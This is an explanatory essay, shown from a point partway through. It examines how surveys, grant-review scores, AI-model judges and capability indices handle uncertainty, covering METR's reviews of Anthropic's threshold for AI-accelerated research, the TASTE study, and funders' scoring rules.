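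The last column of the table comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

The most serious problem was the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from 0 to just under 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that option, and Anthropic could still have reported 0 out of 16. thezvi similarly objects that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold has not ruled it out.

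METR also doubted that staff can judge this accurately, because it had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In the best known trial, published in July 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't show that people have become better at estimating the effect. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must reflect different kinds of work, but it is too wide to put much confidence in any one estimate.

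METR rated three other problems as minor:

- The wording could have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the next level of safeguards, and told staff that it was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. The summaries gave METR no reason to think that the pressure had been strong.
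- Sixteen is a small sample.

Rating the selective follow-up "minor" is fair only if none of the other 11 had misread the question. Some of them may have imagined a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant, but nobody asked them. Correcting mistakes in only one direction will shift the result in that direction, even if every correction is right.

The small sample also limits what 0 out of 16 could have shown. If the 16 had been a random sample of research staff and had all clearly said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed (at the 95% confidence level). That figure describes how common an opinion might be, not whether it is correct.

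Answers about replacing an entry-level researcher also had a validity problem. METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without entirely replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even perfectly accurate answers would not have ruled out that danger.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any key field after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The survey's conclusion was probably right, although the survey itself was weak evidence for it.

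For future surveys, METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted neutral wording, more respondents, and a record of what access each person had to the model and for how long. Beyond surveys, it suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power. It expected Anthropic to correct its report by disclosing the missing answer and restoring the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the improvements in the question. These corrections make the report more accurate about the survey, but they can't recover the probabilities that the survey didn't let staff give.

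### Grant reviewers and their scores

Research funders have relied on expert scores for decades and can sometimes compare them with results. The best-studied funder is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose reviewers score applications from 1 (best) to 9. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a simulation of NIH review. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

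This was a hard test of reliability, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects. Reviewers might agree much more about a set that included hopeless applications, but funders mostly need help choosing among applications as good as these.

Researchers disagree about whether the scores predict results. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicants' track records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed only the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the best 20% of applications, and found that within this group the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive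 ones.

The findings are compatible because a score can be informative across a wide range of quality and still be nearly useless for choosing between the 8th and the 12th percentile. When a funder can fund only about one application in ten, most of its close calls fall in the range that Fang and his co-authors examined. Neither analysis could include projects that NIH had rejected, and citations are a proxy for the value of research.

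NIH has since reduced the role of numbers. For most research grant applications due on or after January 25, 2025, reviewers score the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility, but only judge whether the applicants' expertise and resources are sufficient. This removes separate scores for the researcher and the institution, which might reward reputation. In November 2025, NIH also announced that its institutes would stop relying on paylines, the score cut-offs that many had used to decide what to fund. Officials would instead consider the whole review alongside the agency's priorities. The evidence supports giving up sharp cut-offs, since small differences in score mean little, but it doesn't show that officials will choose better. Applicants will also find it harder to check how an official used discretion than to check a published cut-off.

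### AI models as judges of safety research

An AI model can score a thousand proposals in the time a panel takes to read a few, so it is useful to know whether its scores are any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each set of three. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

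The researchers had a detailed rubric. A 1 meant a typical idea from an AI model, a 3 the sort of idea a research trainee might suggest over lunch, and a 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Despite these anchors, their first scores agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, at each level of confidence that the first researcher reported:

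| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when researchers were strongly confident, and the nine-point improvement in those cases comes from about 70 comparisons, so it could be partly luck. The evidence better supports asking scorers how confident they are and giving little weight to scores they aren't confident in.

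For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one very confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly, because with so few pairs each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

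A newer model is not necessarily a better judge. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out the month after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that they scored near chance on TASTE. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will score proposals as experts do.

The 77% comes from pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, so a funder with an ordinary pile of proposals should expect agreement closer to the original 53%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferred answers. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their answers while the models had not. One of the creators agreed it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another reader calculated that people had spent only about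 ten minutes on each proposal.

The test on the 92 pairs of projects measures whether models agree with researchers. The researchers may be wrong, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI research agents to propose small experiments, predict their results and choose among them. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at coming up with them.

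### How AI judges go wrong

Some of the models' errors in TASTE are easy to reduce. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues dealt with this by asking in both orders and averaging the two answers, and anyone using an AI judge can do the same.

Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question at the top of the page, an error that was harder to remove. They did so despite the rubric's instruction to concentrate on the quality of the idea. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of pairs when the two proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% when they answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect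 is uncertain. It still matters to funders because all applicants to a funding call answer the same question. A funder could hide the text of the call from its AI judge and see how many rankings change.

The models also seemed to use the wrong criteria. Their ratings of which proposal was more important closely matched their own overall preferences but were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings matched the researchers' choices better but had almost no connection with the models' own preferences. A model's overall score may therefore omit a quality that experts care about, even when the model can detect it. Asking for a separate score and written reason for each criterion would at least make this visible.

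Bavaresco (2025) found that models were reliable judges on some language tasks, but their reliability varied greatly with the property they were judging and the expertise of the people they were compared with. It therefore makes sense to test a model on the task it will judge. The developer choosing a safeguard could take pairs of past designs that its experts have already ranked, ask the model to rank them without seeing the experts' answers, and compare how often the model agrees with the experts to how often the experts agree with each other. With about 100 pairs, the margin of error on the model's agreement rate is ten percentage points either way, and reducing it to five takes nearly 400. If the experts agree with each other only half the time, the test can't show whether the model is a good judge.

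Low agreement can also make two things look equal when they aren't. Baig and colleagues ran a side experiment in which researchers compared human proposals with proposals from an AI system, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one kind had been much better.

### What more scorers can fix

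The usual response to unreliable scores is to average more of them. How much this helps depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose every scorer shares a bias of *b* points, and each also has individual errors with a typical size of *s* points that are unrelated to anyone else's. For the average of *n* scorers:

Typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

Suppose scorers share a bias of half a point, and each also has an individual error of one point. The typical error of their average score is about 1.12 points with one scorer, 0.71 with four and 0.56 with 16. Adding more scorers never brings it below 0.5.

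In the Opus 4.6 survey, more respondents would have reduced the effect of one person's odd reading of the question. But if the wording pushed everybody towards low answers, surveying 1,600 people instead of 16 would not have removed that bias. Of METR's repairs, only neutral wording could fix it.

Majority votes have the same limit. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 65% of the time. With nine judges, this rises to 73%. But when judges are wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority worse. If three judges each matched the experts on 31% of pairs, as Fable 5 did on same-question proposals, their majority would match the experts on only 23%.

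AI judges are especially likely to share mistakes. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and current results and asked them to choose what to study next. Where the models' choices differed from those of the papers' human authors, the models sometimes agreed with one another. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since the human authors' choices aren't a perfect standard, but five models with the same preference may be little more than one opinion. Similarly, the two AI judges in Yang's test of safety layers often missed the same dangerous actions.

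Averaging can also hide the reasons for a disagreement. In TASTE, when a researcher was strongly confident, their first score alone had 59% agreement with outsiders, and averaging it with a partner's score did no better, at 57%. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. It attributed 17% to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work, both of which a short conversation can settle. It attributed another 23% to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, which an experiment might resolve. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, which an average would conceal.

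Suppose three assessors give verified access 4, 4 and 2 for resistance to circumvention. Using the average of 3.33 lowers verified access's total to 3.43, which puts it behind data removal. But if the third assessor gave a 2 after learning how cheaply criminals can buy stolen accounts, the right score is closer to 2 than to the average, and the other two assessors should change theirs. If the third assessor misunderstood the design, the right score is closer to 4. The developer should keep all three scores, ask each assessor for reasons before any of them sees the others' answers, and question the 4s as closely as the 2.

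## Comparing an uncertain measurement with a threshold

Reviewers who explain their scores to one another can narrow a disagreement, but they rarely end up with one certain number. A developer ranking designs can treat a close result as a tie, but a developer comparing a measurement with a threshold has to answer yes or no, and the answer can depend on a difference much smaller than the measurement error. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when it had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress and its own central estimate of the speedup was just under 2x.

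### How the policy defines a doubling

Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a warning because faster AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross the threshold if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

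Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary year in which the computing power used for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate, because progress also depends on other inputs.

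The measured speed-up depends on what counts as ordinary progress. In the February 2026 version of the policy, the baseline was the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The July version has two baselines, and progress has to be double both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If a new baseline is 10% faster than the old one, a speed-up of 2.0 becomes 1.82 with no change in the company's progress.

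The policy also requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, but Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself. The policy doesn't say how likely the doubling must be, or by what date, for an expectation to count.

### From 1.97 to "not yet"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, assessed models up to July 15. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied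 a speed-up of 1.97.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that accurately. When METR estimated the pace from a benchmark index three months later, the 95% interval was 1.3 wide, more than 40 times the gap. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described the central estimate, but many readers would have concluded that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. METR suggested that calling the result roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

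This is false precision, even though the public sentence contains no decimals. A yes-or-no verdict can overstate the evidence as badly as a grade of 2.66 does, though less obviously.

Anthropic did say it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal benchmarks were struggling to keep up with its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Readers couldn't tell from this whether the company was 90% confident or 55%.

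METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible. If a threshold is meant to give early warning, models should cross it while the risk is still low.

### What METR measured in the autumn

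METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The table gives their main results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A speed-up of 1 means no change from the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
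|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The index is a version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Roughly, a statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

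That comparison depends on the spacing of the scale, just as the choice between the safeguards depended on how the developer coded the five levels. Moving the zero or changing the unit wouldn't affect the ratio between two rates, but stretching one end of the scale would. If a point near the top represents only two-thirds as much progress as a point lower down, a measured speed-up of 1.9 is really about 1.3. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

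Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and doesn't reflect the choice of which models to include. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3, which would seem very unlikely to someone who took the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as the full range of uncertainty.

The estimate depends considerably on which models are included, and even more on the starting date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In Anthropic's own estimates from spring 2026, the pace rose about 1.9-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6.

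METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison could be misleading instead.

Uncertainty about the cause of the speed-up matters less for deciding whether the threshold is met. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The true share could be well below 80% and still meet the policy's requirement of a plausible, substantial contribution.

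Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict an overall speed-up of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

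Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding those improvements takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a developer can't infer the pace of progress directly from staff reports about their own work, in these polls or in the Opus 4.6 survey.

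### What outsiders could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR couldn't publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Half of Anthropic's own test is whether it should "expect" a doubling, which outsiders can hardly check without the forecasts.

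There are some reasons to trust METR's overall judgement. It took no payment, kept control of its methods and conclusions, and reported that its team wasn't unanimous. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access to companies in future because it criticized redactions. These are good enough reasons to take "about 2" seriously, but they don't help outsiders tell 1.9 from 2.1.

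Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, broadly agreed with METR. In an X post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he wrote that AI was making the company's research faster, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them as necessary to keep valuable information from competitors.

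Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The published measurements don't explain why Anthropic's wording moved from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" in November. One indicator had implied 1.97 in the summer, and the benchmark index gave 1.9 in the autumn. Unpublished evidence may account for the change. But even in August, a company with a central estimate just below 2 and models that were still improving could reasonably have expected a doubling.

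### How likely is likely enough?

Nobody can be certain whether the speed-up exceeds 2, so a developer needs to know the probability that it does and how high that probability must be before acting. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from METR.

Suppose the plausible speed-ups follow a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve drawn on a scale of ratios, with its centre at 1.9. A spread of 0.2 on that scale puts 95% of the curve between about 1.3 and 2.8, roughly METR's interval though somewhat wider at the bottom. Then:

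P(speed-up > 2) = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.9) ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1 − Φ(0.26) ≈ 40%

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the centre is 2, as in METR's overall judgement, the chance is 50%.

Now compare the two possible mistakes. Call the cost of a false alarm 1, and the cost of failing to respond to a real crossing *k*. If the chance of a crossing is *p*, acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and waiting has an expected cost of *kp*. Acting is better when *kp* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means:

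*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

| Cost of a missed crossing compared with a false alarm (*k*) | Act when the chance of a crossing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

At a 40% chance of a crossing, the developer should act if missing it would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether this ratio, *k*, is 10 or 100 can therefore still agree that the developer should act.

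The answer depends more on the curve. If the curve is centred on 1.4, the figure for all developers, and has the same spread, the chance of exceeding 2 falls to about 4%, and acting makes sense only if *k* is above about 26. Someone who finds the two analyses equally credible can average the chances, which gives 22%, still more than twice the 9% trigger for *k* = 10.

The value of *k* also depends on which action the developer is considering. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include fuller logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, ambitious security research and outside review. If the alarm is false, the company has spent money on precautions it would probably need later anyway. But Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the world could become less safe, so a mistaken pause could do great harm. Suppose *k* is 10 for better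 logs and 1 for a pause. At a 40% chance of a crossing, the developer should improve its logs and keep training, rather than base both decisions on a single verdict about whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Setting an early warning

A developer can use the same arithmetic to set an early-warning level. With *k* = 10 and a spread of 0.2, the chance of a speed-up above 2 reaches 9% when the central estimate is about 1.53. If better measurement cut the spread to 0.05, the developer could wait until the estimate reached about 1.87. A developer with less precise measurements should therefore act sooner, which gives it a practical reason to improve them.

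Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up had passed 1.53 by August. In September, the company publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz.

The warning level should also allow for the time a response takes. If stronger security takes six months to build and the speed-up is rising by 0.05 a month, the warning level has to be at least 0.3 below the threshold, plus a margin for measurement error.

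Williams and Freund describe two thresholds for automated research in Anthropic's older policy, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and a later one for a dramatic acceleration. The February 2026 version replaced them with a single threshold close to the later one. By July, Anthropic had acknowledged in the policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding precautions. METR had asked for more leading indicators in May. The events of the autumn strengthen the case for both, since a company that already had a lower threshold would have had less reason to argue over the last few hundredths.

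### Who pays for declaring a crossing

A developer has an incentive not to conclude that it has reached a threshold if doing so would trigger burdensome requirements. Williams and Freund report that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for replacing its fixed safety levels with Risk Reports. Under the older policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

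The decision rule shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a missed crossing is ten times as bad for society as a false alarm, so the right trigger is a 9% chance of a crossing. The developer bears all the delays and lost sales from a false alarm, but only a tenth of the harm from a missed crossing. Its own *k* is then 1, and its trigger is 50%. At a 40% chance, society would be better off if the developer acted, but the developer would be better off waiting. This can affect the outcome even if nobody lies, because when several analyses fit the data equally well, honest staff may find the convenient one more persuasive.

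Milder consequences reduce the problem, but they also weaken the policy. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, so declaring a crossing burdens the company less than it would have under the older policy, but also commits it to less. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk wouldn't provoke the same reaction. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. Their remaining concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

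Where a company discusses a possible threshold crossing may also matter, because it has reasons to mention one in a securities filing that don't apply to a safety report. Investors can sue over serious risks that a company leaves out of a share offering, and rapid progress will attract some investors.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once governments relied on them to control the economy.

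A capability index can describe progress reasonably well as long as nobody gains from a particular result, but once reaching a speed-up of 2 has expensive consequences, a developer gains from staying below it. The developer could keep using benchmarks on which its models already score close to the maximum and have little room to improve, leave out unreleased models, or count the first months of faster progress as part of the baseline. Marketing creates the opposite pressure, and a company that trains its models to do well on benchmarks can raise its index faster than their real ability improves. There is no public evidence that Anthropic manipulated its index in either direction, and it gave METR the unreleased scores that raised the estimate.

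A measure can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure without anyone trying to manipulate it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses Model 2, which Anthropic built for internal use only. On the company's benchmark index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of the earlier Mythos 5, about a month's progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 broad general skills because it didn't need them. If developers build more specialised research models, a general index could rise only slightly while AI takes over much more of the research, which is the development the threshold is supposed to detect.

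Using several measures helps, especially if an outside evaluator chooses some of them after the developer has trained the model. It also helps to agree on the baseline, the models to include and the method of analysis before anyone sees the scores, because that would remove some of the easiest ways to reach a convenient answer.

### The case for a sharp line

The best argument for keeping the number 2 despite this uncertainty, instead of weighing the evidence as a whole, is that outsiders can check a commitment to do Y if X happens but can't check a promise to use good judgement. The developer would also be making that judgement while in a hurry to release a model. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". He accepts that good evidence can justify relaxing a rule, but thinks the bar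 should be much higher than it is now, particularly when a company is about to break the rule.

He doesn't expect companies to meet that standard. He expects a developer to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed one. If he is right, sharp thresholds already constrain companies less than their wording suggests.

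A rule based on probabilities and losses is even easier to manipulate if the developer can choose the assumptions late. With *k* = 10, the developer would act if the curve were centred on 1.9 but wait if it were centred on 1.4. The developer should therefore commit to the method and the value of *k* in advance.

A precise threshold can also account for uncertainty. The developer could promise to act unless an independent evaluator puts the chance of a doubling below 9%. This is as definite as a promise to act at 2, but weak evidence would bring the safeguards forward, whereas it delays them if the developer promises to act only once it has established a doubling. Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The evaluator would need access to the private data and the right to publish its probability even if the developer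 redacted all the supporting evidence.

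## Using scores to decide which safety work to fund

A funder has to compare hundreds of proposals for the same budget, while a developer near a capability threshold has one decision to make. For each proposal, the funder needs to know how much good the next dollar would do. The best-known rubric for this scores problems on scale, neglectedness and tractability, which is how much progress extra effort would make towards solving them.

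### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The framework began at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a more exact version, which the organisation developed to advise people on their careers. The good done per extra dollar is the product of three ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
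- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When we multiply them, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% for a field that spends $1 billion.

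These quantities vary enormously, so 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, with two points for each factor of ten. Adding the three scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Suppose a problem destroys 100 million years of healthy life annually (12 points for scale), 100 people work on it (8 for neglectedness), and doubling their number would solve 1% of it (4 for tractability). One more person is a 1% increase in staff, which would solve about 0.01% of the problem and save 10,000 years of healthy life, the same value 80,000 Hours gives for a total score of 24.

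### How the formula breaks

The formula fails if assessors score each factor by its everyday meaning. If they define tractability as the progress an extra $1 million would make, it already depends on how crowded the field is, so scale and tractability alone give the good done per dollar. Adding neglectedness then gives a field with $10 million in spending four more points than one with $1 billion, which wrongly makes it look 100 times better. 80,000 Hours used to score tractability qualitatively, but redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

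Adding scores also fails on ordinary scales, such as 1 to 5. A problem with 5 for scale, 5 for neglectedness and 1 for tractability totals 11 and ranks above a problem with three 3s, which totals 9, even if the 1 means nobody can make any progress. The logarithmic rubric has a milder version of this fault. Its lowest tractability score, 0, stands for solving 0.01% of the problem, so a hopeless problem gets more credit than it should.

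A high score for a field doesn't mean that the next grant in it will do much good. Funders may already have backed every strong team in a high-scoring field, while an excellent team in a lower-scoring one is about to run out of money. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework ignores how steeply returns diminish in a particular field, and that even a shallow investigation of the field gives better evidence than neglectedness. It also points out that some work achieves little until someone combines all the pieces, so early dollars may do less good than later ones.

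How people define a problem can also change its score. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. An applicant could gain points for neglectedness by describing a project as work on "deception in coding agents" instead of "AI safety". Assessors should then use the same narrow definition when they score the problem's scale, rather than scoring the scale of AI safety as a whole.

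*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* shows that when the factors are uncertain, ignoring correlations between them can bias their product by an amount with no general upper limit. Suppose a danger from AI has two equally likely scenarios. In one, the scale is 100 and doubling the effort solves 1% of the problem. In the other, the scale is 10 and doubling the effort solves 10%. The extra effort is worth 1 unit in both, but averaging each factor before multiplying gives 55 × 5.5%, or about 3 units.

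### How 80,000 Hours uses the factors now

In 2016, 80,000 Hours' scores put risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. But 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the differences between problems are as large as its scores can suggest, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, even though three points represent a factor of about 32.

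80,000 Hours ranks the problems on its current list but doesn't score them. It calls the list its best guess about which problems do best on the three factors, and is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on advanced AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its rankings of those problems depend mainly on older research.

The organisation's website director explained the change in a discussion titled *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. The estimates behind the old numbers weren't "actually driving our views", and the numbers suggested more precision than the organisation had. The director now uses judgement to combine surveys of staff and advisers, internal discussion and the previous list. When a reader suggested scoring the factors that did drive the views, the director replied that the three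 factors still have a substantial influence, but that new scores would probably mislead people in the same way.

Dropping the scores removed some false precision, but it also made the ranking harder to check. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader compared the verbal ratings for AI, nuclear security and factory farming and couldn't see why they produced the published order. Without a rule for combining the ratings, an outsider can't tell whether a ranking that doesn't seem to match them is a mistake or a considered judgement.

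### Votes at the Long-Term Future Fund

Individual grants need a different kind of score. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mostly for AI safety in its later years, described its scoring system in 2023. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold.

That threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.5 from November 2022 to July 2023, then rose to 2.9 when donations were low and good applications were plentiful. A project with an average of 2.7 would have received a grant in June but not in August.

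The managers generally used the score to express how likely a grant was to deserve funding, not how much good it would do per dollar. They scored clear acceptances and rejections less carefully because precision there wouldn't change the decision. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means a grant scored 4.5 wasn't necessarily better than one scored 4. Someone using old scores to study which kinds of project worked best would be relying on the scores the managers assigned least carefully.

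Fund managers used discretion mainly during the investigation. One manager guessed that colleagues made explicit numerical estimates for only 5–20% of Long-Term Future Fund grants. In August 2026, the managers announced that they were closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF* explains that they didn't pass the name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The scoring rule itself is easy to copy. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the same managers work, uses the same scale.

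### The value of each further dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks its reviewers, called recommenders, for more than a single score. They draw a curve for each application showing how much good each additional dollar would do. An algorithm then takes turns allocating money for each recommender, following that person's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

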